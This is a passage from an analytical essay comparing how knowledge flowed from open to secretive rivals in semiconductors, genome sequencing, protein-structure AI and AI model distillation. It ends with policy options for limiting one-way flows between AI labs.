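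Fedasiuk accepts part of this case, and wants the government to punish large-scale fraud without punishing distillation itself. But Fedasiuk also thinks many people in Washington overestimate how much distillation explains. In Fedasiuk's account, R1's efficiency came mostly from a change in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot independently developed its "agent swarm", in which many copies of a model work on a task together. Ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

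NVIDIA chips outside China were also decisive for K3's development, according to a report in The Information that Cornelißen cites. American chips, outputs from American models and Moonshot's own research all seem to have gone into K3. Just Security concedes that the gain from any particular distillation campaign is difficult to measure from outside.

An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers replied that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both could be true. For example, an American model might score 80 on a test where a Chinese lab's model would score 60 through the lab's own work and 75 with the help of distillation. Distillation would then have closed three quarters of the gap, even though the lab's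 own work accounted for 80% of its model's score. Blocking distillation completely would widen the American lead from 5 points to 20, but the American lab would still have a capable competitor whose papers it could read.

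## Semiconductors and the limits of copying

A competitor can buy a computer chip and take it apart, much as it can buy a model's answers and train on them. Either way, it gets the product without the process that made it. Chip makers and governments argued about this kind of copying and about open research decades before AI companies did, and enough time has passed to see who gained.

### Bell Labs and the transistor

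Bell Labs was the research arm of the Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T that ran most of the American telephone network. In 1947 its researchers invented the transistor, the small electronic switch that engineers later used to build chips. In January 1949 the US government sued to split AT&T from its manufacturing subsidiary. The government accused the Bell System of shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market, partly by refusing to license patents.

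While the lawsuit was pending, AT&T shared transistor technology unusually freely. In April 1952 it held a symposium lasting more than a week for companies that had paid $25,000 towards a licence. Bell engineers explained how to make transistors and showed the visitors a working factory, so licensees got some of the tacit knowledge that patents leave out. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) found that use of the transistor spread sharply after this, including into other fields. Both the licences and the symposia contributed, but a later cut in royalties didn't speed up the spread further. Apparently teaching and permission mattered more than price, at least at the rates AT&T was charging.

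The lawsuit ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The Bell System had to license all its existing patents for free and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. Anyone could already read these patents, but companies could now use the inventions without negotiating or paying.

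*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect by how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. These citations rose by 17%, or about 1,000, in the first five years. That is roughly one extra citation for every eight Bell patents, so most of the patents probably led to nothing new. Citations rose by 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies, which had probably found it easier to get licences before the decree.

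None of the increase came in telecommunications. In the version published in 2020, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners and also found a lasting increase only outside that sector. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor could use Bell's patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to.

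Bell therefore gave away a lot without being overtaken, but this is weak evidence against the worry about secretive rivals. The companies that gained most weren't competing with Bell, since the decree kept Bell out of their markets. If Bell had wanted to sell computers, the same disclosures might have hurt it badly.

Bell's knowledge also spread through people who left. Watzinger and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, crediting the lawsuit with letting independent chip makers "really get started". Moore also mentioned two people who left Bell Labs, Gordon Teal for Texas Instruments and William Shockley for his own company in Palo Alto. They took years of practical experience with them, so free patents deserve only part of the credit for Silicon Valley.

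### Soviet copies of American chips

AT&T wanted its licensees to succeed, but the Soviet Union had no such help with most of what it copied. It did start with good sources, some of which the historian Chris Miller describes in *Why Russia Lacks ‘Smart’ Weapons*. A Soviet exchange student, Anatoly Trutko, began studying semiconductor engineering at Stanford in 1959 and later ran an important Soviet chip facility. Another student, Boris Malin, came home from a year in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments chip in his luggage. The official in charge of Soviet microelectronics told him to "copy it one-for-one, without any deviations". Soviet engineers copied chips this way for decades, and some of their tools measured in inches to make copying easier.

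The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) gives the most detailed figures. It names no author, but Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told one recipient that its graphics and style might look familiar, which suggests the CIA wrote it. It describes a commission in Moscow that collected requests from weapons designers and passed them to spies, trade officials and visiting scientists. About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents they brought back each year were unclassified. Between the early 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet Union also acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment, often through dummy companies. One Soviet processor was a modified version of Intel's 8080A.

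The equipment evidently helped, since by the same account the Western lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985. In *Chip War* (2022), Miller cites a 1985 CIA study that found Soviet copies of Intel and Motorola processors appearing regularly, but always half a decade late. Neither lag is clearly shorter than the original one, since Soviet engineers had made their first chip only four years after the Americans. The lag was longer for some complete computers. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* forecast no Soviet supercomputer before 1985, at least nine years after an American company delivered the first commercial one.

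Copying also cost a lot. In the late 1970s the commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year to buy foreign hardware and documents. Soviet industries reported saving about 400 million roubles in research costs in 1980 by using part of what they had received. The two figures cover different sets of acquisitions, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of return.

### Why the copies stayed behind

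Part of the problem was timing. A copier that waits for a chip to go on sale and then needs five years to reproduce it will always be at least five years behind, however accurate the copy. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, the copy enters production with less than a fifth as many components as the newest original. Better spies might obtain a sample sooner, but developing the copy would still take years. The copier can get closer only by working faster or by designing its own chips, and engineers ordered to copy exactly get little practice at design.

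Chip production was harder to copy than chip design. Engineers can see a chip's layout under a microscope, but not the temperatures, chemicals and timings that produced it. These determine the yield, the share of chips that work. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as many as 90% of chips may be faulty early in a product's life, and that manufacturers can get this below 10% by adjusting the process over many production runs. If a batch of 100 chips costs $1,000 to make, each working chip costs $100 at a yield of 10% and about $11 at a yield of 90%.

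Much of this know-how stayed inside one company, and often nobody wrote it down. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that manufacturers lose some knowledge even when they move a new process from the site where they developed it to another of their own sites. They also found that yields rise because engineers deliberately work to improve them, not simply because a factory has made more chips. A Soviet factory with American machines and an American design therefore still had most of this work to do.

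The Soviet Union also had worse materials for copying chips. American chip makers could buy pure chemicals and precision optics from specialist suppliers at home or in Europe, but Western export controls kept many of these from Soviet and East German factories. Kenneth Flamm (2024), in a review of Chris Miller's *Chip War*, adds that chip-making equipment and materials became more complex and Western companies began to specialise in them, so copiers had to import more and more. The Soviet Union had few consumers buying electronics, so its factories made fewer chips and got less practice. One Soviet source that Miller cites estimated that Japan alone invested eight times as much in microelectronics as the Soviet Union did.

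The Office of the Secretary of Defense blamed the Soviet system itself for the continuing need to copy, citing weak incentives, inflexible bureaucracy, isolation from the West and "excessive secrecy", among other causes. The Office was arguing for tighter export controls, so it had good reason to present the Soviet Union as a formidable copier, which makes its account of Soviet weaknesses more believable. It also expected the gap to widen again, because reverse-engineering newer chips would mean tracing hundreds of thousands of connections and mastering more complicated production steps.

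Flamm thinks the Soviet failure may be less clear-cut than Miller suggests. The CIA mostly compared commercial chips, but a military can make a small number of much better ones if it doesn't mind the cost. In the mid-1980s the National Security Agency found keystroke recorders hidden in typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow. Some dated from the mid-1970s, and their circuits impressed the agency's engineers. CIA analysts also estimated that the Soviet Union imported enough chip-making equipment for its military needs, though at a very high price, and that civilian industry suffered most.

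So copying failed as a way to compete in a mass market, but it may have worked well enough for a state that wanted a limited number of good weapons. The Soviet case therefore gives less reassurance to a government worried about a rival's military than to a company worried about its sales.

### The dispute over access to Japanese research

By the 1980s American chip makers were more worried about Japan, an ally that had paid for much of its early technology. Sony, for example, began making transistors under a licence from AT&T's manufacturing arm. Through the 1960s and 1970s, Japanese companies bought many other licences from American companies that couldn't invest directly in Japan.

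Americans complained that knowledge still flowed one way after Japan had caught up. Japanese companies could send researchers to American universities and buy shares in American chip makers. But much of Japan's best applied research took place inside companies that foreigners could rarely enter.

Critics pointed especially to the VLSI project, named after "very large-scale integration", which means putting huge numbers of components on one chip. The Japanese government and five electronics companies worked on it together from 1976 to 1980, and the government paid about 40% of the cost. American critics said that Japanese companies could use the resulting production methods but American companies couldn't. NTT, the state telephone company, also gave Japanese manufacturers its designs and production technology for two generations of memory chips at little cost. The political scientist Daniel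 Okimoto, whom Irwin and Klenow quote, thought the manufacturers couldn't have caught up so quickly without this help.

*Conflict and Cooperation in U.S.-Japanese Science and Technology* recounts how American officials increasingly demanded that their researchers get the same access to Japanese technology as Japanese researchers had in the United States. People called this "symmetrical access". *Bilateral Dialogue on Symmetrical Access to Precompetitive Research*, a grant proposal on Grantome, sought money for researchers from both countries to meet in Honolulu and compare how easily foreigners could enter biotechnology and optoelectronics laboratories.

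The same rules would not have given the United States and Japan equal access to each other's research. Suppose both countries opened all their universities to foreigners but none of their company laboratories. If universities did half of the useful research in the United States and a tenth in Japan, the United States would have opened five times as large a share of its research. To match that share, Japanese companies would have had to admit competitors to their laboratories, which American companies didn't do either.

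On 20 June 1988 President Reagan and Prime Minister Takeshita signed the *Japan Science and Technology Agreement (1988)*. Reagan said it rested on "mutual and equitable contributions and benefits" (Reagan Library, 1988). Some of his staff were sceptical, and a White House science official warned that Japan had made promises before and not followed through, The Scientist reported in *Reagan Aides Question His Pact With Japan*. The two countries' science agreements set broad goals but no specific measures of progress, according to the National Academies' *Goals of U.S.-Japan Science and Technology Cooperation*. Without such measures, it would have been hard to show whether access was becoming more equal.

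### Other reasons for Japan's rise

Open American research certainly helped Japanese companies, but there are other good explanations for their success in memory chips. Cheap capital, with government backing, let them build a lot of factories. They may also have been better manufacturers. One study that Irwin and Klenow discuss estimated that both countries' producers of an early memory chip started with yields of about 2% in 1978. By 1982 the Japanese yield had reached 39% and the American yield 26%, so Japanese factories were getting one and a half times as many good chips from the same material. (These yields come from a model fitted to market data, not from factory records.)

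Japan's later losses in memory chips count against the idea that access was decisive. Its share of the market for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, fell from 90% in the late 1980s to 20% in 1998, according to *Chip War*. American universities had not cut off access during that time. Miller argues that cheap capital had encouraged Japanese companies to care about output more than profit, and South Korean companies, with help from Silicon Valley, overtook them.

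American policy changed too. Irwin and Klenow estimate that a 1986 trade agreement had about the same effect on two generations of Japanese memory chips as a 25% rise in production costs. Flamm attributes most of American companies' sales growth in the 1990s to chips other than memory, such as processors. One-way access may still have been important in the 1970s, when Japanese companies had more to learn. But Japan can't have owed its position mainly to that access, because it kept the same access and still lost most of its market.

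### How much chip makers learned from each other

Irwin and Klenow tested the idea of a one-way flow more directly. They used quarterly sales figures for 32 companies and seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. They had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares, using a standard model of competition between a few large producers. They then asked how costs fell as a company gained experience, which they defined as:

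experience = own output + α × other domestic companies' output + γ × foreign companies' output

Here "output" means all the chips made so far. If α and γ were 0, companies would learn only from their own production, and if both were 1, they would learn as much from a competitor's chip as from one of their own. The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ. A company therefore learned about a third as much from a chip made elsewhere as from one it made itself, with no clear difference between domestic and foreign competitors. Costs fell by about 20% each time experience doubled.

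A spillover of about a third adds up when there are many competitors. Suppose ten companies have each made 10 million chips. With α and γ both at 0.3, each company's experience is equivalent to 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37 million chips, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the other companies.

If one of the ten finds a way to learn from everyone while teaching nobody, it still has 37 units of experience, while each of the others drops to 34. At the estimated learning rate, the secretive company's costs would be about 3% lower than theirs. With only two companies in the industry, the advantage would be about 8%. The pattern matches the earlier arithmetic for many open labs and one secretive one, but these figures use estimates from a real industry. The advantage is rather small, though 8% could still decide which company survives in a business with thin profit margins.

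Irwin and Klenow also tested whether Japanese companies learned from foreign ones but not the reverse. They could reject this one-way pattern for six of the eight products studied, and the data for all eight were compatible with equal learning in both directions. They did not find that Japanese companies learned faster from their own production than foreign companies did from theirs.

This is good evidence against the strongest American claims, but it has limits. It concerns learning from production, while much of the access dispute was about university and laboratory research. It doesn't show whether the knowledge travelled through joint ventures, job changes, conversations between engineers or some other route. The estimates are also sensitive to assumptions. Depending on how strongly buyers respond to prices, a company could have learned two and a half to five times as much from making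 a chip itself as from another company making one.

Experience with one generation of memory chips made a noticeable difference to the next in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven new companies entered and five left. In the two-lab model, every advance that a rival absorbs keeps its value forever, whereas much of what a memory-chip company had learned lost its value within the three to five years that a generation lasted.

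### Copying AI models and copying chips

Software is much easier to copy than chips. Anyone who has a model's weights can duplicate it exactly for almost nothing, while someone with a perfect drawing of a chip still has to build a factory and raise its yield. An AI lab also needs a training run to succeed only once, whereas a chip maker has to repeat its success millions of times. Training code can record much of the process exactly, which a finished chip does not, so a lab that publishes its code and data is sharing something closer to a manufacturing process than to a finished product.

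The Soviet lag of about five years in chips is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI lab can stay ahead. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1. Even a four-month lead can matter, because AI models improve much faster than chips did.

Training a large new model is more like making chips. It needs thousands of advanced processors, which very few companies can make. According to Flamm, a leading-edge production line cost about $1 million in 1965 and costs around $15 billion now, and only three companies still compete at that level. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. A lab can download a training method in seconds, but if it can't buy the processors, it has to wait for someone to solve the same manufacturing problems that held back the Soviet Union.

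Large training runs also need skill that papers only partly convey. The DAPO team's first attempt at R1's published method fell well short of DeepSeek's result, much as a new chip factory starts with a poor yield. But the team published its fixes, so the next lab didn't have to work them out for itself.

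## Biotechnology and the race to sequence the human genome

Between 1998 and 2003, two groups raced to sequence the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project released its data almost daily for anyone to use, while the private company Celera Genomics used that data and restricted its own. This is the closest historical match to a one-way flow from a publishing lab to a secretive one. It is also a better test case than the chip industry, because Celera could load the public data straight into its computers without first building a factory.

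The genome is a sequence of about 3 billion letters, each standing for one of four chemical bases. The public project to sequence it began in 1990 with a 15-year, $3 billion plan and involved laboratories in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan.

### The Bermuda Principles

In 1996 the heads of the project's largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequences online within 24 hours. The practice came from two laboratories, one near Cambridge in England and one in St Louis, that were sequencing the DNA of a small worm. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the rules, says the practice arose both because rapid release helped scattered laboratories coordinate their work and because many worm researchers distrusted the growing number of patents on DNA. Data sometimes came out more slowly than the rule required. A month before the Bermuda meeting, the Cambridge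 laboratory was posting its data weekly.

The scientist Craig Venter launched Celera in May 1998 and promised to sequence the genome within three years. The company planned to release data every three months. When the public project objected, Venter answered that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. Celera later dropped the quarterly releases.

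Celera's arrival also changed the public project, which asked for more money, moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and gave priority to a rough draft. In the two-lab model, the publisher's research is fixed, but here a secretive rival seems to have made the publisher work faster.

The two sides discussed combining their efforts, but the talks collapsed in March 2000. According to the Sanger Institute's *Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership* (2000), the head of Celera's parent company wanted exclusive rights to license the combined data for up to four years. This is the public side's account, since the Sanger Institute was one of the public project's main laboratories.

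### How Celera used the public data

A sequencing machine of the time could read only about 550 letters of DNA at once. Both sides therefore broke many copies of the genome into random fragments, read the fragments, and had a computer join them where they overlapped. Joining them correctly is hard because human DNA contains many repeated sequences, so fragments from different places can match.

The public project first cut the genome into chunks of about 170,000 letters whose locations it knew, then broke up and reassembled each chunk. Celera skipped the first step and broke up the whole genome at once. To keep track of order, it read both ends of longer fragments. If two reads came from the ends of a 10,000-letter fragment, they belonged roughly 10,000 letters apart in the genome.

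Random reads leave gaps by chance, and how many depends on coverage, the average number of times the reads cover each letter. In an idealised genome without repeats:

expected gaps ≈ number of reads × e^(−coverage)

Celera first planned tenfold coverage, which would have needed about 53 million reads and left about 2,400 gaps. It collected 27 million reads, or 5.1-fold coverage, which would be expected to leave about 166,000 gaps. In the company's 2001 paper, *The Sequence of the Human Genome*, Venter, Adams and colleagues say that Celera cut its target to about fivefold and used the public data "to accelerate the project". They also cite their earlier work on the fruit fly, which had shown that a program could assemble a genome with much less than tenfold coverage.

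Celera combined the two sets of data as follows:

1. It downloaded the pieces of sequence that the public laboratories had assembled.
2. It cut each piece into 550-letter fragments, with each fragment overlapping the next by half.
3. It fed these fragments into its assembly program together with its own reads.
4. In a second version, it first used the public data and maps to sort everything into 3,845 regions, then assembled each region separately.

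Celera based its biological findings on the second version. Its own sequencing took just over nine months, so adding another fivefold coverage at the same speed would have taken about nine more. The public data probably saved Celera no more than that in sequencing time, since the company might have stopped short of tenfold coverage anyway.

The totals fit the two-lab model well. Celera had done less sequencing than the public project, with 5.1-fold coverage compared with 7.5-fold, but it had more data to work with because it could use both sets, for a total of 12.6-fold.

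### Whether Celera's genome was independent

The public project and Celera both published drafts of the genome in February 2001. A year later, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three leaders of the public project, argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that Celera had produced neither an independent sequence nor a real test of its method. Celera's paper contained no assembly made only from its own data. The company had also used the public project's maps to place its pieces of sequence on the chromosomes.

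Their main technical objection was that Celera had shredded the public pieces into evenly spaced fragments with large overlaps, which a computer could simply join up again. They tested this on chromosome 22, which public laboratories had already finished. With evenly cut fragments at twofold coverage, half of the sequence lay in unbroken pieces of at least 421,000 letters. With random reads, the equivalent length was about 2,000 letters at the same coverage and only 11,000 at fivefold coverage.

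Celera's scientists, Myers, Sutton and colleagues, in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, replied that chromosome 22 was an unrealistically easy test. It makes up about 1% of the genome, and most of the public data was still rough and full of errors. They repeated the test under harder conditions:

- When their program allowed for errors in the overlaps, the length for chromosome 22 was 256,000 letters.
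- When it assembled shredded public data from the whole genome, the length for chromosome 22 fell to 20,400.
- For all the public data together, it was 6,800.

The last figure weakens the critics' case less than it seems to, because most of the public data consisted of pieces only 6,000 to 8,000 letters long, so the program had recovered much of what was in them. But it also left about three times as many pieces as Celera had started with, so the recovery was far from perfect.

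The public data Celera had used consisted of 677,708 separate pieces. Celera's better argument, made by Myers and colleagues, was that only its paired reads could arrange these pieces over long distances. Half of Celera's published sequence lay in ordered stretches of more than 3.56 million letters, compared with 0.27 million for the public draft. Myers and colleagues conceded that neither of their two assemblies was a completely "pure" use of their method.

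The critics were therefore right that the 2001 paper didn't show what Celera could do alone, though Celera had, as it said, added a lot to the public data it took. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, a 2004 paper by Istrail, Sutton and colleagues, most of them current or former Celera scientists, provided better evidence. It describes an assembly that Celera made in December 2001 from its own reads and a small set of public ones, and compares it with the earlier drafts and the public reference sequence of 2003.

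| | Celera's published draft | Public draft, December 2000 | Celera's later assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Both sides' | Public | Almost all Celera's |
| Share of the 2003 reference covered | 88% | 87% | 93% |
| Share of matching sequence in a consistent order | 79% | 73% | 96% |
| Length that half the sequence reaches in unbroken pieces | 98,000 letters | 110,000 letters | 23,000 letters |
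| Share of large duplicated regions recovered | 36% | 71% | 46% |

Celera could produce a good genome largely by itself, but it did so ten months after the published draft and with better software. Its unbroken pieces of sequence were also much shorter without the public data. Celera therefore seems to have gained mainly time and longer pieces from the public project.

Celera's method handled the duplicated regions poorly. The geneticist Evan Eichler, a co-author of the 2004 paper, told Genome Biology (2004) that strict use of the method would miss them, and that researchers needed the finished public sequence to understand how the regions were structured.

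### Who came out ahead

Both sides had some scientific success. The public project finished in 2003 and produced the reference sequence that everyone used afterwards, including to assess Celera's work. By 2004, scientists had used Celera's method for the vast majority of newly sequenced genomes, according to Istrail and colleagues. Even its critics had expected it to be useful for drafts of other species' genomes.

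Celera made money from its head start. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, reports that drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, while universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Everyone knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but Venter said the drug companies "didn't want to wait for it".

Celera's business of selling genome data didn't last. *Celera to Quit Selling Genome Information* (Pollack, 2005) reported that about 25 companies and 200 academic institutions subscribed at the peak. Revenue reached $121 million in the year to June 2002, but Celera, still losing money, expected only $29 million to $32 million in the year to June 2005. It had replaced Venter in 2002 and turned to developing drugs, and in 2005 it gave its sequence data to a public database. In 2011, Quest Diagnostics agreed to buy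 what remained of the company for about $344 million, net of cash.

Celera had little to sell that the public project didn't already offer or wouldn't soon. Of the 27,882 genes in Williams's data, Celera had sequenced only 1,682, or about 6%, that the public project had not yet sequenced in 2001, and the public project had sequenced those too by 2003. Celera also sold tools and better-ordered sequence, and later mouse and rat data, but customers could get the basic human sequence for free.

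The outcome offers only limited encouragement to AI labs that publish. There is one human genome to finish, so Celera's private knowledge lost its value when the public project caught up. AI research has no such end point, so a secretive lab can replace an old secret with a new one. The public project also didn't need to sell anything. A company that published its data might have run out of money while Celera was signing up subscribers.

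### What Celera's restrictions did to later research

Williams, an economist, asked whether Celera's restrictions slowed other people's research. Celera let academics use its data for free in non-commercial work, but anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. These terms stopped applying to each gene when the public project sequenced it in 2002 or 2003.

Williams counted the scientific papers about each gene up to 2009. She also recorded whether researchers had linked the gene to an observable trait, such as a disease, and whether a laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it. She then made three comparisons:

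- Celera's genes against other genes sequenced in 2001. Celera's had an average of 1.2 papers, against 2.1 for the others. About 3% of them had a diagnostic test, against 5.4%.
- The same gene before and after it became free. While Celera's terms applied, a gene had about 0.11 fewer papers a year, and was 8.3 percentage points less likely to have a known or suspected link to a trait.
- Celera genes that became free in 2002 against those that became free in 2003. The second group fell behind in known links and hadn't caught up by the end of the data.

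The simplest comparison exaggerates the effect, because public laboratories had prioritized genes they already knew were medically important, leaving Celera with less promising ones. The gap shrinks when Williams accounts for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001. The last comparison largely avoids the problem, since the two groups of Celera genes had attracted similar interest beforehand. Overall, Williams estimates a 20–30% reduction in later research and product development.

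That is a large effect for restrictions that lasted two years at most and left academics free to publish. Bargaining may explain part of it. A company that developed a test before asking for a licence had already spent its money, so Celera could demand a high price. A company that foresaw this might not develop the test at all. Williams couldn't observe the negotiations, but most of the licences seem to have come after the research.

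These figures measure how much the restrictions hurt everyone who might have worked on the genes. They don't measure what Celera gained from reading the public data, or show that the restrictions helped it against its rival. The restrictions probably hurt Celera too, because it hoped to earn licence fees from other people's discoveries.

The figures also don't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. If Celera's genes were otherwise typical, a loss of 20–30% on 6% of genes comes to less than 2% of research on all genes. Getting the whole genome two years sooner could easily have been worth more than that. The true loss may be smaller still, because some researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on free ones instead, in which case the gap between the two groups overstates the loss.

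### The Merck Gene Index

A company can also publish data to stop competitors from controlling it. In the early 1990s several firms were collecting short sequences from active genes, a quick way to find genes without sequencing the whole genome. Human Genome Sciences gave the drug company SmithKline Beecham favoured access to most of its data in a $125 million deal. Its competitor Incyte sold subscriptions to six drug makers for a combined $100 million, according to BioWorld.

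Merck, another large drug company, paid for the same kind of data and gave it away. In September 1994 it announced a project with Washington University in St Louis to put gene sequences in a public database. The project contributed more than 220,000 sequences, over 75% of the human sequences of this type in that database, according to the Human Genome Project Information Archive.

Merck said it gave away sequences because they were a basic research tool and the hard work came afterwards. This also suited its commercial interests. Merck made its money from drugs, so it lost little by giving sequences away, whereas a competitor with exclusive control of them could have shut it out of promising research or forced it to pay. Publishing a sequence also made it harder to patent. Merck's competitors could use the public data, but Merck was well placed to use it too because it had a large research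 staff.

The release put some pressure on the more secretive firms. Human Genome Sciences announced that scientists would soon have access to a larger database, and one of its executives told BioWorld that the stir over Merck's agreement had partly prompted the announcement.

Merck's case shows that publishing can destroy the value of what a rival already has, a benefit the two-lab model leaves out. This works best when the publisher earns its money from something else. Celera's parent company was in a similar position by 2005. Its other main business sold laboratory equipment and genetic tests, and executives there hoped free data would bring in more orders.

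### AlphaFold 3 and its reproductions

In a more recent case from biology, the publisher was an AI lab. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company owned mostly by Google's parent Alphabet, described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024. The system predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. The companies explained the method in detail but did not publish the code or weights with the paper. Outsiders could use a website that limited the number of predictions and prohibited commercial use, and many scientists complained that they couldn't check the results properly.

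| Date | System | What its developers released |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 | Paper and restricted website |
| 9 September 2024 | Chai-1, from the start-up Chai Discovery | Weights and code for running the model |
| 11 November 2024 | AlphaFold 3 | Code, with weights for academics on request |
| 17 November 2024 | Boltz-1, from researchers at MIT | Weights and training code, with commercial use allowed |

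Chai Discovery took about four months to match DeepMind's original model on at least one important test. The test has 428 examples of a small molecule attached to a protein, and a prediction counts as correct if it places the molecule within two ångströms (0.2 billionths of a metre) of its true position. Chai-1 got 77% right and DeepMind had reported 76%, a difference of only about four examples.

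The MIT team reported that Boltz-1's accuracy was close to AlphaFold 3's. On proteins from a 2022 prediction contest, 83% of its predictions of how two proteins fit together were at least acceptable, compared with 76% for Chai-1. Boltz-1 came out six days after DeepMind released its code, so the team must have done nearly all of the work from the paper. Withholding the code thus gave DeepMind a lead of four to six months over these groups. Both groups had skilled staff and enough computing power, and could train on the same public archive of protein structures as DeepMind.

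In June 2025 the Boltz team released Boltz-2, which also predicts how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, again with weights that companies could use freely. Chai Discovery, which had also been open, did not release the weights of its next model, Chai-2, and offered access to selected partners instead.

Isomorphic Labs has become more secretive since AlphaFold 3. In February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, a drug design engine it describes as proprietary. The company said IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of unfamiliar proteins and molecules. The comparison shows that Isomorphic has made progress, but AlphaFold 3 was 21 months old by then, so it is a poor measure of the company's lead over the best open models. Isomorphic's researchers can read everything the Boltz team publishes, though there is no public evidence of how much of it they use.

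Investors think the closed approach is worth paying for. Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November 2026, while Boltz, by then a company, raised $110 million during the year, according to Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*. Isomorphic also has Alphabet's backing and is developing its own drugs, so secrecy can't account for the whole difference in funding. Its announcement (Isomorphic Labs, 2026) reports positive laboratory results, but Isomorphic had not begun clinical trials. It is too early to say whether either approach produces better medicines.

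### Private data from drug companies

The groups that reproduced AlphaFold 3 could catch up partly because its most important training data was public. Drug companies hold many structures and binding measurements that they have never published. A company can download Boltz-2, train it further on this private data, and keep the result private, because Boltz's licence doesn't require it to share anything.

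In 2025 AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and several other drug companies began working together to adapt OpenFold3, an open model similar to AlphaFold 3, using their private data on molecular structures. Each company trains the model on its own machines and shares only the changes to the model, so no competitor sees its data. The companies get the improved model for their own use.

Partnerships could give closed AI labs similar access. In November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a research collaboration with MSD. MSD, known in North America as Merck, is the company behind the Gene Index. If partners like MSD share private measurements, Isomorphic could train on data that the open groups can't get.

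Such an advantage could last much longer than Celera's. The public project could sequence the same human DNA and make Celera's version unnecessary, but outsiders can't repeat a company's experiments on a compound whose structure they have never seen. They would have to run their own experiments to get comparable data, which is slow and expensive. It is still unclear how much private data improves these models, because the companies that could measure this have little reason to publish the answer.

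## Ways to limit or balance a one-way flow

DeepMind gained a few months on its rivals by withholding AlphaFold 3's code, but this annoyed scientists who wanted to check its results. Other ways of limiting a one-way flow involve similar trade-offs, because a measure that keeps knowledge from rivals usually keeps it from other people too.

### Publishing later, or publishing only safety work

An embargo such as DeepMind's delays rivals' access to research. OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to produce spam and fake news. It described the model in February, released bigger versions in steps and kept the biggest back until November. By August, two young researchers from Brown University had posted their own copy, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in computing. The staged release had therefore held back people with very little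 money for about six months. A rival company could presumably have copied the model sooner, though OpenAI was mainly trying to prevent misuse.

A lab can change what its rivals read by publishing selectively. In 2024, Anthropic described its policy as publishing safety research and holding back findings about capabilities. Bostrom favoured something similar in 2016, writing that it seemed desirable to let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. A lab may even want rivals to copy its safety methods, since an accident at one lab could hurt everybody.

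In the two-lab example, with a = 0.7, suppose the lab publishes only a fifth of its advances and its follow-on research shrinks in proportion. Its lead then grows by 4.8 advances a year, compared with 6 if it publishes nothing and zero if it publishes everything. But this assumes that safety papers are about as useful to the rival as the lab's other papers, and some have been far more useful.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. The method trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and researchers developed it largely to make AI systems do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI published a paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained this way. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By that measure, the alignment method described in the paper improved answers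 more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. OpenAI later used the same approach for ChatGPT.

Research on how models work internally has the same problem. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Within a year, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere used a test based on them to help design H3, a rival to the Transformer architecture.

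A lab that publishes selectively also decides which findings are too useful to release. It could be tempted to withhold an embarrassing safety result on those grounds, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether that was the real reason.

### Sharing only with labs that share back

A group of labs could address the imbalance directly by sharing methods only among its members, so that a lab that contributes nothing gets nothing. In the earlier case of ten open labs and one secretive lab, each open lab makes 73 advances a year and the secretive one makes 80. If the ten share only with each other, they still make 73 each, but the outsider drops to 10. It then has a strong reason to join, because membership would bring it back to 80.

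The arithmetic overstates the club's benefits in two ways. First, staff would still change jobs and competitors would still distil models. If 30% of the members' work leaked to the outsider this way, and the outsider absorbed 70% of that, it would make 31 advances, not 10. Second, a member could withhold its best work without losing anything, so the club would need a way to detect this.

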